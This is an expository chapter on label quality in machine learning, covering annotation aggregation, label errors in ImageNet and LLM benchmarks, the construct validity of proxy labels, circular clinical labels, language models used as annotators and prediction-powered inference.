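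In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) used a version of Dawid and Skene's method to relabel ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos, which researchers use as its test set. They kept the original label for about half of the photos because all the image models they consulted agreed with it. For the rest, five raters said whether each of up to eight suggested labels applied. On 256 photos that experts had also labeled, simple majority voting had a precision of 90.8% and a recall of 71.8%, and the team's method did better. For animals, the team counted the original ImageNet label as a sixth rater's answer, because it drew indirectly on expert websites. Some of the improvement may have come from adding this label, whose mistakes were less likely to match those of the raters.

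Lack of independence is a bigger problem when the annotators are language models. Asking one model the same question five times is cheap, but if one answer is wrong, the others tend to be wrong too. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested seven models on 250 items and found strong correlation between repeated judgments of the same item in every setting. Using different models can help if they make different mistakes, and in that case *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid and Skene's method over majority voting.

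A single model's repeated answers can still be useful if they don't count as separate votes. In *BayesPath* (2026), an AI model looked at several views of each tissue slide and named the organ each time. The researchers adapted Dawid and Skene's method so that all the views of a slide together carried the weight of one vote. Without any true labels, they identified the model's main mistakes, such as labeling heart tissue as muscle.

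### Disagreement as noise or as information

Both majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method assume that every item has one true label and that disagreement is a sign of error. This is reasonable for labeling snakes, but *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing line of research that rejects the assumption for subjective tasks such as detecting offensive language, where people with different experiences and values may all have good reasons for their answers.

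Suppose a fifth of annotators belong to a group that a phrase insults, and only they find it offensive. If a developer picks five annotators at random, the majority will call the phrase offensive only about 6% of the time. Voting suppresses minority answers whether or not they are mistakes, so the arithmetic is the same as when it raised accuracy from 80% to 94.2%. Dawid and Skene's method can make this worse by assigning members of the group high error rates, which reduces their influence on other posts too.

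Researchers who want to preserve disagreement would train the model on the spread of answers, so that it predicts, for example, that 20% of people will find a phrase offensive, or would model annotators separately. The argument for removing disagreement is that some of it comes from carelessness, which a model trained on the spread will also learn to predict. A website also has to decide whether to delete a post, and a predicted percentage isn't enough to make that decision.

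Chew and colleagues try to work out how much of the disagreement in a dataset is of each kind. They borrow from psychology and survey research, where people have long treated an answer as a true value plus error. In the version for tasks with one right answer, the tendency to give the correct label is

*Y* = *μ* + *β* + *ρ* + *σ*,

and a higher *Y* means a higher probability of being correct. Here *μ* represents the item's true label and *β* the difficulty of the item. Annotators' lasting characteristics, such as expertise or strictness, go into *ρ*, while *σ* covers passing influences such as tiredness. For subjective tasks, they add a term *δ* to *μ* for an annotator's own stable interpretation of that item.

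A single round of labels isn't enough to tell a stable interpretation from a slip, because either can produce an unusual answer. An annotator who sees the item again later will probably stand by an interpretation but correct a slip. The researchers therefore used VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs with two rounds of judgments. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained why. Two months later, the same annotators judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it.

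When the researchers counted any label that differed from the consensus as an error, the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for others. But they had identified the ambiguous items from the annotations themselves, so some link between ambiguity and error was inevitable. When they counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, differences between annotators mattered far more than differences between items.

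They also modeled whether one annotator (the judge) would accept a label given by another (the author). The variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, 0.23 between pairings of author and judge, and 0.02 between authors. These figures only weakly support Chew and colleagues' conclusion that the task is closer to having several valid answers than one. By their own formal criterion, the variance between authors and between pairings should be much larger than the variance between items, but it was much smaller. The large variance between judges could simply mean that some were stricter than others, and there were only four judges.

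The study acknowledges that two people may consistently agree because they rely on the same shortcut, so their agreement doesn't prove that both have a valid interpretation. It gives stronger evidence that the sources of disagreement can be separated than that this task has several right answers. Its practical advice depends on which source is largest. If some items confuse everybody, developers should clarify the items and instructions. If annotators differ consistently, developers should record who gave which answer and keep the disagreement in the data.

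### Errors in finished test sets

Errors that survive voting end up in benchmarks, the shared test sets that researchers use to compare models. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. They used confident learning to avoid checking every label by hand. This method takes a model's predictions for examples it wasn't trained on, estimates how often each category gets mistaken for another, and flags the labels that fit the predictions worst. Five Mechanical Turk workers then examined each flagged example, or a sample of them for the two largest datasets. The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers accepted it.

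The datasets had an average error rate of at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of sketches. The minimum for ImageNet was about 6%. When experts examined ImageNet photos that the method had not flagged, they found problems with 16% of them, which raised the overall estimate to nearly 20%. In about half of those cases, the original label was right but another label was too.

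Correcting the errors left the overall ranking of 34 image models largely unchanged. But on the photos with a correctable error, the ranking by corrected labels was almost the reverse of the ranking by original labels. NASNet fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Part of this reversal is unavoidable, because a model that gives the original label for such a photo can't also give the corrected one.

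Still, the larger models matched wrong labels more often. They had probably learned some of ImageNet's systematic mistakes from its training photos, although Northcutt and colleagues didn't establish the cause. By their estimate, ResNet-18 would be a better choice than the larger ResNet-50 if these mislabeled photos made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%. A company with messier data than ImageNet could therefore pick the wrong model by trusting its test labels.

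Beyer and colleagues found a related effect across the whole test set. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with about 0.86 points on the new labels among the weaker half of their models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Photos of desktop computers help explain this, because most of them also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match ImageNet's label about 30% of the time, but two strong models matched it 71% of the time. They had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet's procedure tended to produce.

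Volkov and colleagues relabeled the same photos from scratch with seven trained annotators, who met in a group chat, revised the category definitions as they went and could consult models' suggestions. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the photos had several correct labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. On the new labels, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, partly because accepting any correct label makes the test easier. EVA-02, an image model trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at about 91%. The ranking of the ten models they tested changed in the middle but not at the top or bottom.

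Even careful relabeling efforts can disagree about which original labels are wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that the two sets of new labels agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the photos. By Beyer and colleagues' labels, 15.7% of the originals were wrong, compared with 11.1% by Volkov and colleagues' labels under Guo's way of counting.

### Audits of current benchmarks

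When models do well on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the questions that models still get wrong. This also selects for wrong labels, because a model that correctly answers a mislabeled question is counted as wrong. Guo measured this effect with 66 image models trained on ImageNet's labels. All of them failed on 1,892 of the 50,000 photos, and among those with a clear result from relabeling, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labeled photos of a single object, which are what a hard benchmark is meant to collect.

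Published benchmarks differ in how many label errors they contain. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the photos taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. The estimate for ImageNet-A is 10%, no higher than for ImageNet. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear photos of single objects from those the models had misclassified, which may explain the difference. Guo also found that correcting the labels of ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet photos changed the best model's accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, though some of the top ten models moved by up to two places in the ranking.

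Difficult written questions have similar problems because few people can check the answers. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had experts and AI models check each one. 668 questions passed unchanged, and the team revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some revisions corrected only the explanation, and many of the unsettled questions needed expertise the team lacked, so the nearly three quarters that did not pass unchanged can't all be counted as wrong answers.

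Models' scores rose by roughly 8 to 12 percentage points on the revised exam, but their order stayed the same apart from one tie. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7 points to 5. Some of the rise could come from the checking process, since models also suggested corrections to the exam. Human experts made the final decisions, but if the suggestions swayed them, the new answers would favor the models.

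Benchmark questions can have problems other than wrong answers. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI system inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major problems, such as vague instructions, missing software and tests that reject good solutions, in 25.7% of the tasks. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. People reviewed 56 of the major problems and fully confirmed 73% of them. The true share of flawed tasks could therefore be lower, although the system also missed some known problems.

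Such flaws affect programming benchmarks in practice. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and gave two of its tasks as examples of unreliable grading. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) dates that announcement to February 23, 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that an audit of a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, flagged 200 of its 731 tasks, some because the tests required file names or behavior that the instructions never mentioned. After repairs and removals, 642 tasks remained.

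Auditors increasingly look for errors by finding questions where models agree with each other but not with the official answer. This can mislead them because models, like people, can share a mistake. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions where at least half of the models chose the same unofficial answer. Among the 998 flagged questions with a verdict, the official answer was wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%. Changing all of these answers to match the models would have introduced far more errors than it removed.

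Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, get more information from the same kind of data by considering how capable each model is. Better models are more likely to give the official answer to a sound question, but less likely to give it when it is wrong. Using the answers of 114 models, they ranked questions by how strongly they showed the second pattern, and 95% of the top 200 appeared to have wrong labels. But that verdict came from GPT-5.4's summary of other strong models' judgments, so the check shares some of the method's dependence on models.

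They found by manual inspection that many errors came from older datasets, which benchmark builders had copied without checking. One reward model looked suspicious because it agreed with the apparent mistakes 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen these questions in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

Deciding what counts as an error is harder when the label is a preference. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined HH-RLHF, a collection of people's choices between two chatbot answers. In the test set of 8,552 pairs, one AI judge confirmed 191 errors, at least two of three judges confirmed 118, and all three agreed on only 38. The rest could be mistakes that some judges missed, or choices on which reasonable people would differ.

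### Clues that annotators leave in the questions

Even if every label is correct, a benchmark can be a poor test because the questions contain clues to the answers. The best-known example involves the task in VariErr, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In two large collections of such questions, SNLI and MNLI, crowd workers read a sentence and wrote new ones that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a classifier that was given only the sentence the worker had written, and it did far better than guessing.

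Telling whether one sentence follows from another requires reading both, so the classifier must have used patterns in how workers wrote, called annotation artifacts. In their work on benchmark audits, Wang and colleagues treat this as the classic case of researchers finding a flaw through patient manual effort.

Suppose a dataset has 300 questions, 100 of each type, and hurried workers often wrote contradictions by adding "not". The word appears in 60 of the contradictions and in 10 questions of each of the other two types. A classifier that answers "contradicts" whenever it finds "not" and "follows" otherwise gets 60 of the contradictions and 90 of the "follows" questions right. This artifact raises its accuracy to 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, although the classifier has learned nothing about how the two sentences relate.

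More annotators wouldn't fix this, because they would all agree on the correct labels. A held-out test set from the same workers would reflect the same habits. Developers can check for the problem as Gururangan and colleagues did, by removing the part of the question that a model should need and seeing how well the model does without it.

One possible remedy is to remove the questions that such a classifier gets right, but this has the same weakness as building a benchmark from models' failures. Guo cites research on language datasets which found that filtering out easy examples tends to keep the ones on which annotators agree less. A developer who filters this way therefore needs people to check the labels of the remaining questions.

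## Testing whether a label measures the target

Someone who knows the species can correct a mislabeled photo of a snake, but nobody can look up how much care a patient needs or whether a defendant committed an unreported crime. For such targets, developers have to gather evidence that the label measures what they want. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many harms from unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct, meaning a quality that can't be observed directly, and the way a system measures it. They borrow their tools from psychology, education and political science, where researchers have long had to defend measures of qualities such as intelligence and social class.

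One example is Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes. It measured income over a rolling month that began when the person applied. Someone who received a monthly salary of £1,000 on March 30 and again on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The system recorded both payments correctly, but its rule for calculating monthly income from them was wrong.

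### Seven questions about cost as need

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts. The table applies each part to the label in the care-management programs, which used medical costs as a proxy for medical need.

| Part | Question | Answer for cost as need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, since sick people usually cost more |
| Content validity | Does it cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, it leaves out care that patients needed but didn't get |
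| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of need? | Only partly, since Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also capture something it shouldn't? | Yes, access to care |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict what need should predict, such as later emergencies? | Partly, but a label built for emergencies did better |
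| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers already know about need? | Poorly, since it understates how much sicker Black patients were |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Healthier white patients get places ahead of sicker Black patients |

Cost does best on face validity, which is the weakest evidence. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) compares face validity to a statistical test, because it can rule a measure out but can't confirm it. Convergent validity depends on which other measure the label is compared with. Costs would agree well with the number of doctor's appointments, but a patient who can't get to a doctor scores low on both, however sick they are.

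Whether a label measures the target also depends on what the predictions are for. In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) examined four tools that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They objected that readmission measures how much care people use rather than how much they need. This is a serious flaw if a hospital uses the scores to decide who needs the most help. But the hospital in their scenario wanted to reduce readmissions, so the label was close to the target.

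### Inexpensive checks

The easiest check with data is to compare how common the label is with how common the condition should be. If a good survey finds that 10% of local adults have depression and a clinic's records show it in 4% of its patients, the records probably miss many cases, unless the clinic's patients are unusually healthy. A matching rate is less informative. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have depression, and the label misses 50 of them and wrongly marks 50 others. The label marks the right number of patients, but half of those it marks don't have depression.

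Reading individual cases can catch such mistakes. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that experts read the highest- and lowest-scoring cases, then some borderline ones, before anyone runs formal tests. It deals with measures of text, such as a novelty score based on how far a language model places a paper from earlier ones. A large distance could mean a new idea or just different jargon, so the experts judge whether the ranking is plausible and what seems to drive it.

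If experts have already labeled some cases, the ones where their label differs from the proxy are the most useful to read. In each, the proxy is wrong, the expert is wrong or the definition is vague. Reading these cases won't reveal mistakes that the proxy and the expert share, and a doctor who labels cases from charts can't find an illness that nobody wrote down.

The next step takes more work because it requires a trusted measure for enough people in each group. Overall agreement isn't enough because it can hide a large difference between groups, as in the first section's invented example.

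### What to compare between groups

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, define more exactly when a label is unbiased between groups. The condition depends on whether the construct causes the proxy or the proxy causes the construct.

When the construct causes the proxy, as health need causes healthcare costs, people with the same need should have the same distribution of costs whatever their group. If *Y* is the construct, *Y′* the proxy and *A* the group, then *Y′* must be independent of *A* given *Y*. The condition is different when the proxy comes before the construct, as smoking comes before lung disease. If a health service used smoking as a proxy for future lung disease, people who smoked the same amount would need to have the same risk whatever their group, so *Y* must be independent of *A* given *Y′*. The proxy would fail if one group also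 breathed in dust at work, because its members would have a higher risk than others who smoked the same amount.

Suppose a fairness audit finds that people with the same score have different label rates in different groups. If the label is caused by the construct and meets the condition for such labels, the construct must also differ between those groups at that score. Finding no difference in label rates is weaker evidence that the construct is the same, because a noisy label can hide a real gap.

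A biased label can also make a fairness fix harmful. Mhasawade and colleagues trained a model to predict costs from the synthetic version of the care-management data, without using race. At the score where doctors would start to consider a patient for the program, white patients had higher costs than Black patients. A developer who trusted costs might conclude that the model was unfair to white patients and add race as a feature. Adding race made costs equal at that score, but it widened the gap in chronic conditions, leaving Black patients even sicker relative to white patients with the same score.

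The researchers could see this because they assumed that chronic conditions were an unbiased measure of health, although undertesting could bias that measure too. Their method requires at least one unbiased proxy, and they say it is unclear how to identify a biased proxy without one.

### Labels computed from the model's inputs

A label can also be too easy to predict, as kidney disease may have been in the project described earlier. Hospital researchers often create disease labels by applying an official definition to patients' measurements, and a model that gets the same measurements as features can simply relearn the definition.

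Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, demonstrated this with 620 intensive care patients in Mannheim, Germany. They used the liver part of SOFA, a score for organ failure. The liver part depends entirely on the level of bilirubin in the blood. Levels up to 1.2 milligrams per deciliter score 0, levels above 11.9 score 4, and fixed cut-offs separate the scores in between.

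A neural network with 43 features, including bilirubin, predicted the right score 97% of the time. When the researchers withheld bilirubin at test time, the network predicted 0 in 99.7% of cases and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about the same as always predicting 0. The model was therefore useless when bilirubin was missing, and anyone who has the bilirubin value can look up the score without a model.

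The network failed partly because it had not learned other patterns, as Hagmann and colleagues argue, but a network trained without bilirubin also reached just 76%. The other measurements apparently added little to accuracy, and the circular label had hidden how hard the task was.

Their procedure for finding circular labels has two steps:

1. Look for the smallest set of features from which a simple model can reproduce the label almost perfectly.
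2. Add the other features and check whether they now contribute nothing.

Bilirubin alone explained 100% of the variation in the liver score, and four other related measurements together explained 26%. The procedure also works on a finished model, using its predictions in place of the labels.

The procedure can miss part of a definition, though. Under Sepsis-3, a widely used definition, a patient has sepsis if doctors suspect or have confirmed an infection and the total SOFA score is at least 2. The procedure found only the infection condition, because about 98% of the records with an infection also met the SOFA condition. An infection's date in the records came from the first antibiotics and blood cultures, so a model meant to give early warning of sepsis could be detecting that a doctor had already acted. A review that Hagmann and colleagues cite found rule-based labels of this kind in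 21 of 22 studies of sepsis prediction.

Good documentation would expose many circular labels without any statistics. *Healthsheet* (2022), a questionnaire for describing health datasets, includes questions about which definition produced a label and which tables and features went into it. A developer can compare that list with the model's inputs and remove any overlap, but this doesn't make the definition right. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) points out that predicting a label well is only as useful as the criteria used to define it.

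### A formal test of discriminant validity

Discriminant validity is hard to judge informally, because a good measure may correlate with something it isn't supposed to measure. Students from richer families may get better grades, for example, so a model that predicts grades well will also predict family income to some extent. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a relative standard. The tester chooses one or more acceptable outcomes, such as grades, and a forbidden one, such as gender. The model passes if its scores predict the acceptable outcomes better than the forbidden one. With several acceptable outcomes, the test works like this:

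1. For each outcome, use held-out data to convert the model's scores into probabilities of that outcome.
2. For each person, calculate a loss for every outcome. The loss is larger when the model gave a lower probability to what actually happened.
3. Rank the outcomes by loss for each person, and average the forbidden outcome's rank over everyone.
4. Shuffle the losses within each person many times, to see how often chance alone would rank the forbidden outcome as badly.

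Passing the test is evidence that the model isn't mainly predicting the forbidden outcome. Any other result is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small.

Coston applied the test to a model that used law students' admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year law grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for only 2.4%. It didn't pass for race, recorded as white or non-white, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. A second version, trained to hide race, didn't pass either.

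The result for race is weaker than it looks, because 93% of the students were white. If a model gave everyone the same score, step 1 would turn that score into a 93% chance of being white and roughly a 50% chance of above-median grades. For every white student, the loss would be much smaller for race than for grades, even though the score contains no information about either. Step 1 doesn't remove this effect, although Coston presents it as a way to keep differences in how common the outcomes are from distorting the comparison. Without step 1, both versions of the model would have passed for race.

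AUC is better evidence against the original model because it doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. The model's AUC was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades, the outcome it was trained to predict. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the dataset was missing some non-white students. The version trained to hide race had a correlation of 0.10 with race and between 0.14 and 0.21 with the acceptable outcomes, so its failure may be due more to the 93% than to anything it learned.

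Coston also tested COMPAS scores, with rearrest as the acceptable outcome, and got inconclusive results for both race and being under 25. Coston emphasizes that passing the test would not have shown that rearrest is a good measure of crime, because the test doesn't cover convergent validity.

### Comparing candidate labels with 1,024 records

Coston's test requires a trained model. AEquity, the measure that Gulamali and colleagues introduced, can help a team choose a label earlier. It assumes that if a label means the same thing in two groups, the people it marks as high risk should have similar records in both.

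The researchers took 1,024 records from the care-management data, about 3% of the total, balanced between Black and white patients. They compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as labels. For each label, they trained a small neural network to compress and reconstruct the records of high-risk patients, separately by race. They used how quickly the network's errors fell as it got more records to estimate how many it would need to learn each group.

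With total costs as the label, the estimates for Black and white patients differed by 0.47 on a scale where each point represents a doubling, so one group would need about 1.4 times as many records as the other. The difference was also statistically significant for avoidable costs, but not for chronic conditions (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). The AEquity results therefore supported using chronic conditions as the label, which Obermeyer and colleagues had also found to be fairer.

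This is a useful result for so few records, but similar records don't prove that a label measures need. If two groups tend to have different illnesses, a correct label will mark patients whose records differ between the groups. A label that misses the same illness in both groups could still do well on this test. AEquity also ranks only the labels a team already has.

### When other features reveal the group

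The harm a biased label does depends partly on the features. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* tested this on seven datasets by changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, leaving the test labels unchanged, and measuring the gap in recall between the groups. It also trained a separate model to predict each person's group from the other features. The table shows four of the comparisons.

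| What the model predicts, and the disadvantaged group | AUC for predicting the group | Recall gap, original labels | Recall gap, 20% changed | Recall gap, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease in chest X-rays, women | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| High income, women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Not reoffending, African Americans | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, people who aren't white | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

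A model can learn to find less disease in women only if it can distinguish women's X-rays from men's, and this model could do that almost perfectly. In the income data, removing the features that best revealed which group a person belonged to reduced the harm.

A small gap between groups can occur because bad labels harm every group. In the employment data, the features contained little information about race, so the model's mistakes weren't confined to one group, and recall fell for white people too. This is partly why the model was fairer than the one for X-rays.

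Adding more people from the disadvantaged group to the training data is a common remedy for unfair models, but it did little here. Even removing the whole group usually changed the gap much less than changing all its positive labels. When 20% of those labels were changed, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap than keeping it in for six of eight comparisons, although most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

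Developers can run the same check by trying to predict group membership from their features. A high AUC shows only that bias would be more likely to fall on one group, not that the label is biased. The experiments changed labels at random within a group, whereas real omissions often vary with income, location or type of illness.

### Four levels of checks at Meta

The right check also depends on whether a team needs correct labels for individuals or only a correct average. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package from Meta that treats these as separate questions and compares a proxy with a trusted label at four levels.

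| Level | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Do the cases with trusted labels resemble the whole population? | Experts reviewed mostly suspicious accounts |
| Unit | Does the proxy match the trusted label case by case? | The proxy misses most scams |
| Estimate | Does the proxy give the same overall answer? | It puts the share of scams far too high |
| Domain | Does the relationship hold at other times, in other places or in other experiments? | It worked last year but not this year |

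Meta used the package to look for a cheap way to estimate how many accounts on a messaging service were scams. Experts had labeled about 42,000 of more than a million accounts and found that 31.9% were scams. But these accounts came from a review queue that contained far too many suspicious ones. After the team gave more weight to the kinds of account that the queue had underrepresented, the estimate fell to 3.0%. (Meta altered the published figures slightly to protect confidential data.)

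One of the three candidate proxies had agreed closely with the experts before this correction. Afterward, that proxy caught only 17.3% of scams, and the best of the three caught 31.6%. The team rejected all three. Even the 3.0% is uncertain, because a few accounts made up much of the total weight.

A second case had almost the opposite result. A financial team at Meta wanted to know whether product changes affected unpaid bills, but had to wait at least 60 days to find out. A model could predict the unpaid amounts immediately, though poorly for individual customers. Its predictions got the direction of the effect right in 23 of 27 comparisons from 22 experiments. Meta decided to use the model to judge whether a change helped, but not by how much. A hospital could not use such a model to choose patients, because the predictions would need to be right for each person.

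The order of the checks matters because the team would have accepted a proxy that fails on ordinary accounts if it had compared proxies and experts only on the queue. Darmon and colleagues consider the final level's results unreliable with fewer than five past experiments or periods.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this work compulsory for high-risk systems, which include many tools used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Article 10 requires the companies that provide these systems to state their assumptions about what their data measure. They must also check for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

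The duty to state assumptions comes closest to addressing construct validity. A hospital's billing records could be complete and free of errors and still be a poor measure of medical need. But the law doesn't say which tests are enough. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* criticizes the law for leaving companies unsure how to show they have done enough to find and correct bias.

These duties don't apply yet. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026. Mills reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) that this delayed the deadline for the high-risk uses listed in the Act by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. Other high-risk systems, such as AI in some medical devices, have until August 2028. The data requirements did not change. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than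 real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

### Flaws that only trusted labels reveal

Some flaws in a label can't be detected from the data a developer already has. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients from the same group and each mark 120 of them as in need. At the first hospital, only those 120 are in need. At the second, 200 are in need, and the staff missed 80 of them at random. If patients with the same features are equally likely to have a positive label at both hospitals, the two datasets will look the same. A model will get the same held-out score on each, and a developer who has only the features and labels can't tell which hospital missed patients.

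A second proxy helps test a label only if it doesn't have the same gaps. Costs, prescriptions and diagnoses all miss a patient who never sees a doctor, so they can agree closely and still be wrong.

Doctors could settle the question by examining some of the patients without a positive label. If they assessed a random 200 of the 880 patients each hospital had marked as not in need, they would find nobody in need at the first hospital and about 18 people at the second.

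## Correcting for a poor label with a small trusted sample

The second hospital could also use the doctors' random check to estimate how many patients its staff missed. The 18 people in need make up 9% of the 200 patients examined, and 9% of the 880 unmarked patients is about 79. Adding the 120 marked patients gives an estimate of 199 in need, close to the true 200. But the check wouldn't identify the other 61 missed patients, so the hospital still wouldn't have correct labels for training a model.

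Estimating a quantity is therefore easier than training a model, because errors on individual cases don't matter for the estimate once their average has been measured.

### Language models as annotators

The cheap labels now often come from language models. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) call these models "instant annotators" because they can classify thousands of posts or survey answers in minutes. Social scientists then use the labels as data, for instance to compare how much abuse two groups write.

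Suppose 20% of the posts in each group are abusive, but the model mistakes one group's slang for abuse. It flags 35% of that group's posts and 25% of the other's. With 5,000 posts from each group, the standard error of the gap (how much it typically varies between samples) is about 0.9 percentage points. The false gap of 10 points is 11 times as large, so it would pass any test of statistical significance. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can distort results by any amount if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying.

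The direction of the distortion can depend on the model. According to *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a model that is too lenient can make a website look safer than it is, while one that leans towards neutral answers can make the public look less polarized than it is. Switching models halfway through a project could reverse the finding, even if nothing else changed.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a conclusion. They collected 37 labeling tasks from published social science and had 18 language models do each one with several prompts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. One hypothesis, for example, was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

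When the human labels showed no significant difference, labels from the best model, GPT-4o, showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The average risk of a wrong conclusion, with the two kinds of hypothesis weighted equally, was 31% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the smallest models. Because of that equal weighting, 31% is not an estimate of how many published findings are wrong.

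Wrong conclusions were most common when the human labels gave a p-value near 0.05, the usual cut-off for significance. If a few changed labels move the p-value from 0.04 to 0.06, this counts as a wrong conclusion even though the evidence has hardly changed. But errors were still common far from the cut-off. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated difference was off by 40% on average.

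Much stronger models have appeared since and would presumably do better. In this study, though, a Llama model with almost nine times as many parameters as a smaller one reduced the risk by only 5 points. In one task, even labels with an F-score of 0.96 led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time.

The "hacking" in the title means any wrong conclusion caused by the choice of model or prompt, including accidental ones like these. It can also be deliberate. A researcher who picked from the study's models and prompts could have found a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, or for 70% using only the seven best models. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report every combination they try.

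### Prediction-powered inference

A small set of trusted labels can remove the distortion. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) present a general method whose simplest case is an old tool from survey statistics. To estimate an average, it adds two numbers:

average cheap label in the large dataset + average of (trusted label − cheap label) in the trusted sample.

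Suppose a language model flags 30% of 10,000 posts as abusive. An expert labels a separate random sample of 500 posts and finds 100 abusive, while the model flags 150. The model raises 60 false alarms and misses 10 abusive posts, so it labels 86% of the sample correctly. Counting each false alarm as −1 and each miss as +1 gives an average correction of (10 − 60) / 500, or −10 percentage points. This lowers the estimate for the 10,000 posts from 30% to 20%.

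The original 30% would have looked very precise. Its standard error is 0.5 points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from 29.1% to 30.9%, nowhere near the truth. The standard error of the corrected estimate takes the expert's small sample into account:

√(variance of the errors / 500 + variance of the cheap labels / 10,000) = √(0.13 / 500 + 0.21 / 10,000),

which is 1.7 points. Ignoring the model and using only the expert's 500 labels would also give an estimate of 20%, with a standard error of 1.8 points. The correction has removed the bias, but the 10,000 cheap labels have added only as much precision as about 70 more labels from the expert.

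A more accurate labeler would help much more. With 10 false alarms and 10 misses in the sample, the standard error would be 1.0 point, and matching that with expert labels alone would take about 1,670 of them. If the sample instead had 90 false alarms and 10 misses, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one based on the expert's labels alone.

Researchers can avoid that last outcome by giving the cheap labels less weight. They multiply every cheap label by a number λ, in both parts of the formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, however biased the labeler is. Setting λ to 0 ignores the cheap labels and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. For an average, *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the best choice as

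λ = *N* / (*N* + *n*) × Cov(*Y*, *f*) / Var(*f*),

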